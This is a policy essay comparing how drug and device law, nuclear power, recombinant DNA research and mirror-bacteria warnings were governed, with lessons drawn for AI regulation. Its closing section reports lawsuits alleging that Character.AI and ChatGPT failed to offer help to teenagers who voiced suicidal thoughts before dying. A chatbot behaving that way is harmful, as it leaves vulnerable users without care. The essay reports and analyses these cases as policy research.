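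Congress adopted a compromise for devices in the same 2022 law. A manufacturer can submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This approach suits software that reads medical scans, for example, because the maker can say in advance what counts as a correct reading. It would suit a general-purpose AI model less well, because neither the developer nor the regulator can list everything people will use it for or every new ability that further training might produce.

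Rogers's age thresholds do not transfer easily to AI either. They come from devices whose failures engineers had studied for decades, while AI companies replace their leading models within months. Lawsuits could cover some of the harms that review misses, and people have begun suing AI companies. If legislators offered approved AI models the protection that Medtronic had, they would have to decide which version it covered and whether it would still apply after an update that no regulator had examined.

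## Nuclear power: state monopoly, capped liability and mutual inspection

American drug law regulated a market that private companies had already created, but the government took control of nuclear energy before a private market existed. When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, the technology's destructive power was well known, because American bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki a year earlier. But nobody had yet run a nuclear power station or knew how one might fail.

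### State ownership, at home and abroad

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over the Army's bomb project in January 1947, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Act provides for "Government control of the production, ownership, and use of fissionable material" (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction). Since no company could own the fuel, none could run a reactor as its own business.

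Congress defined a category of information called Restricted Data, which covered bombs, the production of fissionable material and its use for power. Everything in the category stayed secret until the AEC chose to release it, even if a private scientist had worked it out without government help. *Security Classification of Information* describes this as a continuation of the wartime project's "comprehensive, rigid controls".

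The monopoly did little to stop other countries from building the bomb. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested one in 1949. Britain, a partner in the wartime project, built its own after the Act cut it off from American research.

American officials also proposed an international monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, list seven plans for international control between July 1944 and June 1946. The most developed was the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer did much to shape. It proposed an international authority that would own the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, including all uranium mining, processing, conversion and enrichment (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

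According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report recommended ownership over inspection on the grounds that a body which only enforced rules would know too little to recognise a threat. Ownership also makes cheating easier to define. If no country may run an enrichment plant, an inspector who finds a country running one doesn't have to work out what it is for.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added swift punishment for violators, which no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and rejected the plan. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk, and proposed international limits on AI computing would have to solve the same problem.

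In 1954 Congress ended the domestic monopoly with a new Atomic Energy Act, which let private companies build and own reactors under licence from the AEC. The AEC had to promote the industry as well as regulate it until 1974, when Congress separated the two jobs and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

### Who pays for an accident

Even with permission to enter the market, utilities largely refused to do so without affordable insurance, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). In 1957 a study for the AEC estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, but private insurers were willing to cover only $60 million.

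Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that September. It required operators of large reactors to buy the private cover, promised another $500 million from the government, and capped total liability at the sum of the two, $560 million. That was 8% of the property damage in the AEC's own worst case. Later amendments replaced the government's money with the industry's, and the maximum has grown. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the figures for 2025:

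| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | A pool of American insurers, in return for yearly premiums | $500 million per site |
| Shared industry pool | The owners of all 95 participating reactors, after an accident | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, if a court finds that damages may exceed the first two layers | 5% more, or about $0.75 billion |
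| Anything above that | Nobody has a duty to pay, but Congress must consider further relief | No fixed sum |

The first three layers come to about $16.3 billion. Most of that has not been collected, because owners pay into the shared pool only after an accident, and no accident has yet cost enough to require those payments. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal costs, including living expenses for families who had left the area.

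A site pays an average of $1.5 million a year for $500 million of private insurance, or 0.3% of the amount covered. If the insurers only broke even, that price would imply one full payout per site about every 330 years. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that the insurers successfully price the risk they bear and work hard to price each site separately. But their loss at each site is capped at $500 million, so the premium contains almost no information about the chance of a catastrophe.

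### The case for the cap and the case against it

Supporters say the nuclear industry would not have existed without the liability cap. They made this argument from the beginning, for reactor suppliers as well as utilities, according to an earlier briefing by the Congressional Research Service (2018). It is plausible for 1957, when insurers had no accident record, although the companies making it stood to gain. It is less plausible now that the industry has decades of experience. Congress first passed the Act for ten years and has kept renewing it, most recently until the end of 2065.

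Critics call the cap a subsidy because someone other than the industry bears the losses above it. *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020) cites a 1990 economics article that analysed it in those terms. The size of the subsidy depends on the probability of a severe accident, which nobody knows well. Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of damage to the public, leaving about $84 billion above the cap. If the yearly chance is 1 in 100,000 per reactor, the cap is worth about $840,000 per reactor each year. At 1 in 10,000 it is worth $8.4 million, still only about a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour a large reactor produces. The subsidy is modest in expected value, but if an accident happens, the cap could leave people living near the plant uncompensated.

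The other objection is that an operator whose liability is capped takes less care. The shared pool makes this worse because owners pay the same amount for each large reactor, whoever was at fault (Congressional Research Service, 2025). After a $10 billion accident, insurers would pay the first $500 million and reactor owners would split the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. A company that owned only the reactor that failed would pay 1% of the damage it had caused.

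A meltdown also destroys the operator's own plant, which limits how much the liability cap weakens the incentive to prevent one. Three Mile Island's owners lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months, and the clean-up cost about $1 billion. They would have had good reason to prevent the accident even if they had owed the public nothing. The cap matters more for precautions that protect only outsiders, such as building further from a city or making a containment building stronger than the rules require.

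Even without the cap, no utility could pay all the damages from a large enough accident, though the cap's critics also tend to compare it with full payment. For damages up to about $16 billion, victims are probably better off with the shared pool than with a claim against a bankrupt utility. The pool does little to make a utility careful, so regulators and other operators have to make sure it is. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws lessons for AI from this arrangement. A shared pool would be harder to build for AI, because only a handful of frontier developers could share the cost.

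### Operators who inspect one another

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began with a minor fault. A relief valve then stuck open, and operators misread what was happening. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977. The crew there recovered, but the operators at Three Mile Island never received the lessons from that incident.

A presidential commission told the industry to set and enforce its own standards as well as follow the regulator's. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). One of its founders told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that people in the industry had equated safety with regulatory compliance.

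The fullest public description of how INPO works is in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying plant data, two weeks on site, and one or two weeks writing up and reviewing its findings. Inspectors watched crews handle simulated emergencies and looked at how managers dealt with mistakes, an approach INPO deliberately chose over checklists.

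INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. At an annual conference, INPO's president took the utilities' chief executives into a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites had a 1, and 10–15% had a 3 or 4. The chief executive responsible for a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant the plant would shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

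INPO's grades also affected insurance. Utilities insure their own plants against damage and lost output through a company they jointly own, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charged less for sites with top grades. It also required its customers to belong to INPO or show that they had an equivalent, though no utility had ever tried the second option. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the insurers who covered harm to the public did not receive INPO's reports, so at that time the grades could not influence what operators paid for that cover.

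INPO's authority became clear at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where its inspectors had been reporting serious problems since 1984, including operators asleep on duty. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, submitted a restart plan, but a panel assembled by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

*Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994), based on more than a hundred interviews, gives the best-known explanation of why companies submitted to mutual inspection. Before 1979, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". The accident at Three Mile Island that year taught them that the public and the government would judge all of them by the worst operator. A second meltdown could close plants across the industry, so every owner had a stake in how the others ran theirs. Rees called the result communitarian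 regulation, meaning control by a community of peers with a shared sense of what a responsible operator does.

Devanney, a blogger who is highly critical of the NRC, puts more weight on the shared insurance pool, which made plant owners insure one another. That may be part of the explanation now, but in 1979 a reactor's owner could owe the pool at most $5 million for one accident. Losing the right to run a plant worth hundreds of millions of dollars was a much bigger threat.

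World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports figures that INPO's chief executive gave the oil spill commission in 2010. In the 1980s, a typical American reactor produced 63% of its maximum possible output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010, the figures were 91% and zero, and workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen by a factor of six. NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in 2026, includes a chapter by INPO that puts the industry's median on a similar measure of output above 93%.

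It's hard to know how much of this to credit to INPO. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a paper by the industry's trade association, NEI, also credits the regulator and its later focus on the largest risks. Every American plant joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. A plant that runs smoothly also doesn't necessarily have a low chance of disaster. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither the NRC's inspectors nor INPO's had caught it in time.

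The system also depends on secrecy. INPO argues that people would be less candid if outsiders could read its reports, which is probably true. But residents near a plant cannot learn its grade, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has asked whether inspectors paid by the industry can be impartial. In 1991, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. It did find that in 1982 the NRC had cut one kind of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six, partly because INPO was doing similar work. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC had also decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

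Other industries would struggle to copy INPO. It began among regional monopolies that rarely competed for customers and ran a small number of similar designs at fixed sites. *Changing Business as Usual* notes that oil companies had more information to keep from one another and worried that rivals or officials would accuse them of breaking antitrust law. AI companies have both problems, which is one reason to choose embedded evaluators from outside the industry over inspectors on loan from competitors. INPO also works alongside a regulator, the NRC, that can close a plant. INPO can suspend a member, but only the NRC can take away a licence.

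### What a new reactor design has to get through

The NRC can certify a reactor design before anyone has chosen a site for it, so later applicants need not argue about the design again. NuScale, an Oregon company with a small modular reactor, applied at the end of 2016 with about 12,000 pages of documents. It said preparing the application had cost more than $500 million. The NRC's staff finished their technical review in 2020, and certification took effect in early 2023. By then NuScale wanted to sell a more powerful version, which needed further approval and received it in 2025.

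Some of that $500 million paid for engineering that any responsible designer would do, but few start-ups can raise that much before selling anything. The NRC also bills applicants by the hour for its reviews, so a company with an unfamiliar design pays for the time the regulator spends learning about it. Similarly, the first maker of a new kind of medical device waits longer for the FDA.

The rules also favour established technology because the NRC wrote most of them for large reactors cooled by ordinary water, which make up the existing fleet. A company that wants to use molten salt or sodium has had to request exemptions from requirements that make no sense for its design. Existing plants have some protection from new rules, a mild form of grandfathering. The NRC must generally show that a change would bring a substantial improvement worth its cost before imposing it on them, unless the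 change is necessary for adequate safety.

Economic and construction problems, as well as licensing, help explain why America stopped building reactors. Utilities were already cancelling orders in the mid-1970s, before Three Mile Island, as electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive. In 2012 the NRC licensed two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, whose design it had already certified. They entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost roughly $35 billion, against an original estimate of about $14 billion. Most of the overrun came after licensing, from unfinished engineering, faulty components and the bankruptcy of the main contractor, Westinghouse.

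*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks American costs down by component. It found that later plants of a standard design cost more than the first, the opposite of what usually happens in manufacturing. Indirect expenses such as supervising workers accounted for more than half of the increase in costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that.

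This doesn't rule out regulation as a cause. If a safety rule requires more documents and more checks on each weld, the cost may appear in the accounts as supervision, so the effects of regulation and management are harder to separate than either side tends to suggest. But a faster licence would not have fixed Vogtle's problems, and plans for NuScale's first power station, in Idaho, collapsed in 2023 because its expected price rose and too few customers signed up.

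### Making it easier to say yes

Congress began loosening the process with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which cut fees for companies developing advanced reactors, among other things. President Trump went much further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. According to POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026), the order requires the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on extending the life of old ones within 12, rewrite its regulations, and weigh economic and national-security benefits alongside safety. In the order, Trump complained that the government had authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, but only two authorised since then had entered commercial operation.

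The NRC has changed a great deal in a short time:

- In March 2026 it adopted Part 53, an optional set of rules that suits any type of reactor. Applicants calculate the probabilities of different accidents and use the results to decide which equipment matters most for safety. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, notes that the final version dropped a proposed duty to keep radiation doses to the public "as low as is reasonably achievable".
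- In July it proposed a further 553-page overhaul, which it hopes to finish around the turn of the year, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.
- In October it let applicants reuse test data from reactors that the energy and defence departments had sponsored. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports objections that some of this data may be classified, which would make independent review harder.
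- In November it set strict deadlines for the hearings at which opponents can challenge a licence. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) calls these the biggest changes to its procedures since 2004.

The reforms should help newcomers. TerraPower, which is building a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, has received the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades. Rules that fit its technology are clearly better than a long list of exemptions, and they need not reduce safety.

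Other changes reduce the number of people able to object. The NRC has an independent expert committee, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which Congress established in 1957. A rule published in November 2026 would confine it to reviews that the law requires and to "novel or noteworthy" issues, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). It would also end the committee's regular reviews of the agency's safety research. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. The agency is also losing staff, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those leaving were its most experienced people. An 18-month deadline is safer when the agency has enough experts to meet it. An instruction to weigh economic benefits also brings back some of the conflict of interest that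 Congress tried to remove in 1974.

If the reforms do make reactors more dangerous, the accident record may not show it for decades. Suppose the yearly chance of a severe accident doubled from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 at each of America's 94 operating reactors. The expected interval between accidents would fall from about 106 years to 53, but the next 20 years would still most likely pass without one. Inspectors' reports and near misses would reveal the change sooner, if the people reading them had the time and independence to act.

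## Recombinant DNA: a research moratorium and a citizens' review

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments, although no one was known to have been hurt by them. The American drug laws, by contrast, came after deaths, and the first law on nuclear energy came after two bombings.

### A new technique and a gut bacterium

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources, often different species. By 1973 biologists could cut DNA at chosen points with proteins called restriction enzymes. Some of these leave "sticky" ends, so any two pieces cut by the same enzyme will join. A biologist could splice a toad gene into a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy and sometimes pass to one another), put the plasmid into a bacterium and let the bacterium make copies of the gene.

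The usual bacterium was *Escherichia coli*, strains of which live in the human gut. Biologists worried that an altered strain might escape, settle in people and pass its new genes to bacteria that cause disease. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was planning to give *E. coli* a hybrid molecule containing DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work.

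Nobody knew how dangerous the experiment was. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccines, but the available data on several million recipients suggested no change in cancer rates. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, for most of the controversy.

### Seven months without certain experiments

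In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they lacked. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting early the next year.

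Many scientists protested the pause, but it was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It ended in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, where about 150 people met for three and a half days. Berg chose the participants. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the conference ended.

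The scientists at the meeting nearly failed to agree. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the pause lifted without the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed. On the last evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists about negligence, strict liability and how the labour department might regulate their laboratories. Fredrickson recalls that this made them more determined to finish the job themselves. The threat of lawsuits helped produce rules before any harm had occurred, much as Shavell's theory would predict, although the scientists seem to have feared losing control at least as much as paying damages.

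The organisers wrote a statement overnight and put it to the conference the next morning. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Stanley Cohen, another signatory of the letter. Cohen objected that he had not seen the final wording. A new NIH committee adopted the statement the following day as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

### Precautions that could be relaxed

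Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They sorted experiments into four levels:

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
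| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, entry for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the room, weakened host bacteria |
| High | Making organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological disruption | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested hosts |

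They advised against a few experiments altogether for the time being, such as copying toxin genes or growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

The weakened hosts were the most original part of the scheme. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, urged colleagues to breed bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that safety would not depend only on walls and careful technique. The NIH later required that no more than about one in 100 million cells of such a strain be able to preserve the inserted DNA in ordinary conditions. A dense culture has about a billion bacteria per millilitre, so a spilled drop of 0.1 millilitres could leave about one survivor. A ten-litre spill could leave about 100,000, so volume mattered even with a safe strain.

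Berg and colleagues called their risk levels interim assignments, to be revised "upward or downward in the light of future experience". A laboratory that used a safer host organism could work in a simpler room, which gave researchers a reason to develop safer hosts. The NIH kept this structure in its guidelines of June 1976, with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and separate grades for the host. Because the guidelines were conditions on grants, the NIH could amend them without waiting for Congress. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist, had warned at Asilomar that the recommendations might become legislation, which would have been much harder to change.

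Even so, the NIH was slow to relax its guidelines. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, experts concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. Fredrickson notes that one of the Asilomar working groups had already made similar calculations, but the participants had no time to absorb them. The Harvard Crimson's *Recombinant DNA* (1977) reported an overflow crowd at the NIH's open meeting on looser guidelines in December 1977, but the agency made no substantial change until the end of 1978. Other questions were harder to settle in advance, because the experiments that might have answered them were restricted. This was Collingridge's dilemma on a small scale. The weakened bacteria offered a partial way out, since researchers could begin with a version that was less likely to survive an accidental release.

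### A citizens' court in Cambridge

No member of the public had a vote at Asilomar. Ann Arbor, Michigan, was the first city to try to regulate the research, according to Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025). The most visible local effort came in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a $600,000 P3 laboratory. Some Harvard biologists objected, a local newspaper took up the story, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci called hearings. He told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet," according to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976).

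In July 1976 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, written by critics of the research while the moratorium was in force, describes it as covering only P3 and P4 experiments. Some later accounts describe it as covering all recombinant DNA work, and they differ on its length. The council replaced the moratorium with an ordinance on 7 February 1977, which suggests the affected research waited about seven months.

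The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. The city manager, Sullivan (1976), explained in a letter to the council why he had rejected two obvious ways of filling it. A panel of supporters and opponents would spend its time trying to win over the neutral members, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable scientists without fixed views. He appointed nine residents instead:

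- the city's health commissioner, as chair
- a businessman who had been mayor
- a former city councillor
- a nun who worked for a Catholic hospital
- a member of a neighbourhood committee
- a structural engineer
- a physician who specialised in infectious diseases
- a public health nurse
- Sheldon Krimsky, who taught urban and environmental policy at Tufts University

The board was less neutral than Sullivan intended. Scheffler describes Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that had campaigned against leaving the decision to biologists.

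Cambridge Day reports that members met twice a week for four months and ran the board like a jury, hearing arguments from both sides. They could hire consultants, demand laboratory plans and question the universities' safety committees. They wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". No experiment could literally meet that standard, but they unanimously recommended letting P3 research go ahead with extra safeguards.

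The council adopted their proposals 9–0. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance No. 874* (1977) required P3 experiments to use a specially weakened host, and required laboratories to test new organisms for antibiotic resistance and try to monitor whether bacteria were living in their workers' intestines. The city banned more hazardous experiments and could fine violators $200 a day or close their laboratories. If the NIH later lowered an experiment's containment level, a new city committee had to approve the change, so the rules were harder to loosen in Cambridge than elsewhere.

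David Baltimore of MIT, one of the organisers of Asilomar, complained that the city forbade work the NIH allowed, and Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere until their laboratory was ready. But The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually* reported that Matthew Meselson and George Wald, two Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, were both impressed by the board's work. Its members had months to study the evidence, a chance that voters in referendums, such as those on data centres in 2026, rarely get. The board could only advise the elected council, which had the power to refuse permission under the city's long-standing authority over public health.

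### Why the pause held

The 1974 pause was voluntary, with no legal penalty for breaking it. It helped that few laboratories could do the work and that several leading scientists in the field had signed the letter. Most American laboratories depended on the NIH, which also funded some in Europe, so a biologist who ignored the pause risked offending the agency that funded grants and the people who reviewed applications. According to Cassata and de Chadarevian's *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (2025), the European Molecular Biology Organization also helped shape guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic.

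Researchers also gave up little by pausing. The pause covered two types of experiment, would probably end with an upcoming conference, and delayed no products, since the technique had no practical use yet. The slowdown that AI companies proposed in 2026 would also involve few developers, but they would have far more money at stake and no common funder.

Commercial interest was already growing. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Herbert Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause. Boyer, who had also signed the letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

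### The companies outside the rules

The NIH guidelines bound researchers who took federal money, but privately funded companies could ignore them. Congress considered several bills but never extended the rules to private firms. This gap grew with the industry. Scheffler estimates that commercial uses soon made up at least 95% of all work with recombinant DNA.

Cambridge's ordinance had no such gap, because it covered every experiment in the city. In California, some companies avoided towns that looked likely to regulate, and Genentech settled in industrial South San Francisco partly for that reason. But when Biogen, a Swiss-based company, looked for an American laboratory in 1980, it chose Cambridge. It wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and according to an internal document that Scheffler quotes, "the battle […] has been fought" in Cambridge, while nearby towns were still uncertain.

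Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste, accept inspections and help pay for them. It refused to seek a new permit every year, because the city could then have closed an expensive plant at any renewal. The council accepted an annual inspection instead and passed a revised ordinance in 1981. Another start-up, Genetics Institute, tried to set up in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. Two hundred residents came to a meeting, the city would not issue a permit, and the company eventually moved to Cambridge.

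By 2024 about ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules, and the industry's trade group had promoted Cambridge's as a model. Banks and landlords asked for proof of city approval before lending or renting to biotechnology firms. Scheffler argues that the rules helped the industry grow by making its prospects predictable. His evidence shows that firms came to value stable rules, but the universities would have attracted them anyway, and the industry also flourished in California. The rules at least did not keep newcomers out, perhaps because compliance cost little compared with building a laboratory. Residents lost some of their influence, since the trade group's model ordinance gave decisions to local health boards rather than public hearings.

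### Restraint, control or a false alarm

Admirers of Asilomar believe the scientists there put safety ahead of their careers and kept public support for a technique that now produces insulin. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, Cobb (2025) thinks people who use insulin should be grateful for both genetic engineering and Asilomar.

Critics reply that the scientists kept control by choosing the questions. By 1975 the organisers were mostly asking how the research should proceed, rather than whether it should. Science for the People sent an open letter demanding public participation, which the conference never formally discussed. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, regretted the absence of ecologists. Berg later wrote, in a passage quoted in *Trust in Science*, that scientists had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". An anniversary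 essay republished by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that such self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy for a while but bred distrust. The Cambridge review supports the critics in one respect, because the ordinary residents who heard the evidence did not impose crippling restrictions.

Others think the alarm was a mistake. None of the feared epidemics or cancers appeared, even after the NIH relaxed its rules and companies began growing altered bacteria by the thousand litres. Containment alone could hardly explain their absence, which is good evidence that the original danger was small. Fredrickson objects to judging the 1975 decision by what people learned afterwards, and he is surely right about the pause itself. Seven months was a short delay to accept when nobody could rule out spreading a cancer virus. The strict rules of 1977 and 1978 are harder to defend, because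 better evidence was available by then.

Asilomar also could not bind governments. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, compare it with the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states that took effect a month later. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and sent scientists to Asilomar, but still ran a huge secret biological weapons programme.

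More than 300 people attended an anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, among them social scientists, regulators, artists and 60 younger participants, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. They discussed five broad themes, including biological weapons. Inf'OGM, a campaigning site critical of genetic engineering, reports that they produced no joint statement. A wider group may be fairer, but participants in the original conference could agree partly because they were so alike and had so little to decide.

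### Mirror bacteria

A warning about mirror bacteria in December 2024 has given the method a new test. Many of the molecules of life come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves. Living things build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It would find less food it could digest, but if it survived, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

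Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) reported that nobody had made a mirror organism, and that the 38 scientists who warned against them thought one was probably at least a decade away. The scientists wrote that nobody should create mirror organisms "in the absence of compelling evidence for reassurance". Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that some of them had previously pursued that goal with a $3 million government grant, and that their 300-page technical report is full of words such as "may" and "possible".

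Their request goes further than Berg's. The 1974 letter asked for a short delay to experiments that laboratories could already do, whereas the mirror-life proposal is a ban with no end date, and anyone who wants it lifted must first produce evidence of safety. This is the strong version of the precautionary principle. It seems reasonable here because the possible harm is irreversible and the ban would sacrifice little. The Carnegie Endowment points out that mirror bacteria appear to have few benefits, and that scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere broadly agree about the risk. Researchers can also study how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules without building anything that reproduces.

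According to RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories*, there is no established way to decide which work on mirror molecules to restrict. These molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* argues for allowing them while screening orders for synthetic DNA and limiting work aimed at whole organisms. But the same research produces parts for a mirror cell. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board, quoted by BBC Science Focus, noted that laboratories had already built enzymes that copy mirror-image genetic material. The hardest case may be a mirror version of the ribosome, which cells use to assemble proteins. It could make mirror drugs far more cheaply, but it would also be one of the main missing parts of a mirror bacterium.

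## Chatbots and harm to users: governing through the courts

No one needed government permission to release a chatbot in 2022, when Character.AI and ChatGPT both reached the public. American lawmakers left the courts to deal with any harm the chatbots caused. Families of users who died by suicide have since sued both chatbots' makers, which makes chatbots the clearest example so far of governing AI after harm has occurred.

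### Two deaths and the response

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, many of them created by other users. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in November 2021. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, describes an allegation that Google had decided that year not to launch the model itself. Google employees had reportedly worried that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to the text. If so, they foresaw roughly this kind of harm before the product went on sale, but no rule required the start-up to act on the warning.

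Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming a deep attachment to Character.AI's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She alleged that the company did not offer help or alert her when he expressed suicidal thoughts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026).

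Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. In August his parents sued ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI (*Raine v. OpenAI*), alleging that the product was defective and that the company had failed to warn parents of known dangers.

| Step | Character.AI (*Garcia*) | ChatGPT (*Raine*) |
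|---|---|---|
| Release | September 2022 | November 2022 |
| Death | February 2024, 17 months after release | April 2025, 28 months after release |
| Lawsuit | October 2024, 8 months after the death | August 2025, 4 months after the death |
| Main design change | October 2025, 12 months after the suit: an end to open-ended chat for under-18s | September 2025, 1 month after the suit: parental controls |
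| First ruling on the legal claims | May 2025, 7 months after the suit | None yet |
| Outcome | Settlement in January 2026, 15 months after the suit | Still pending after 15 months |
| California's chatbot law, SB 243 | Signed in October 2025, about 20 months after the death | Signed 6 months after the death |

Both companies made these changes before any court found them liable. It's hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed, because political pressure was growing at the same time. Character.AI announced its restriction on minors about two weeks after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, and about six weeks after Garcia (2025) testified to a Senate committee. The lawsuits also helped produce the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026).

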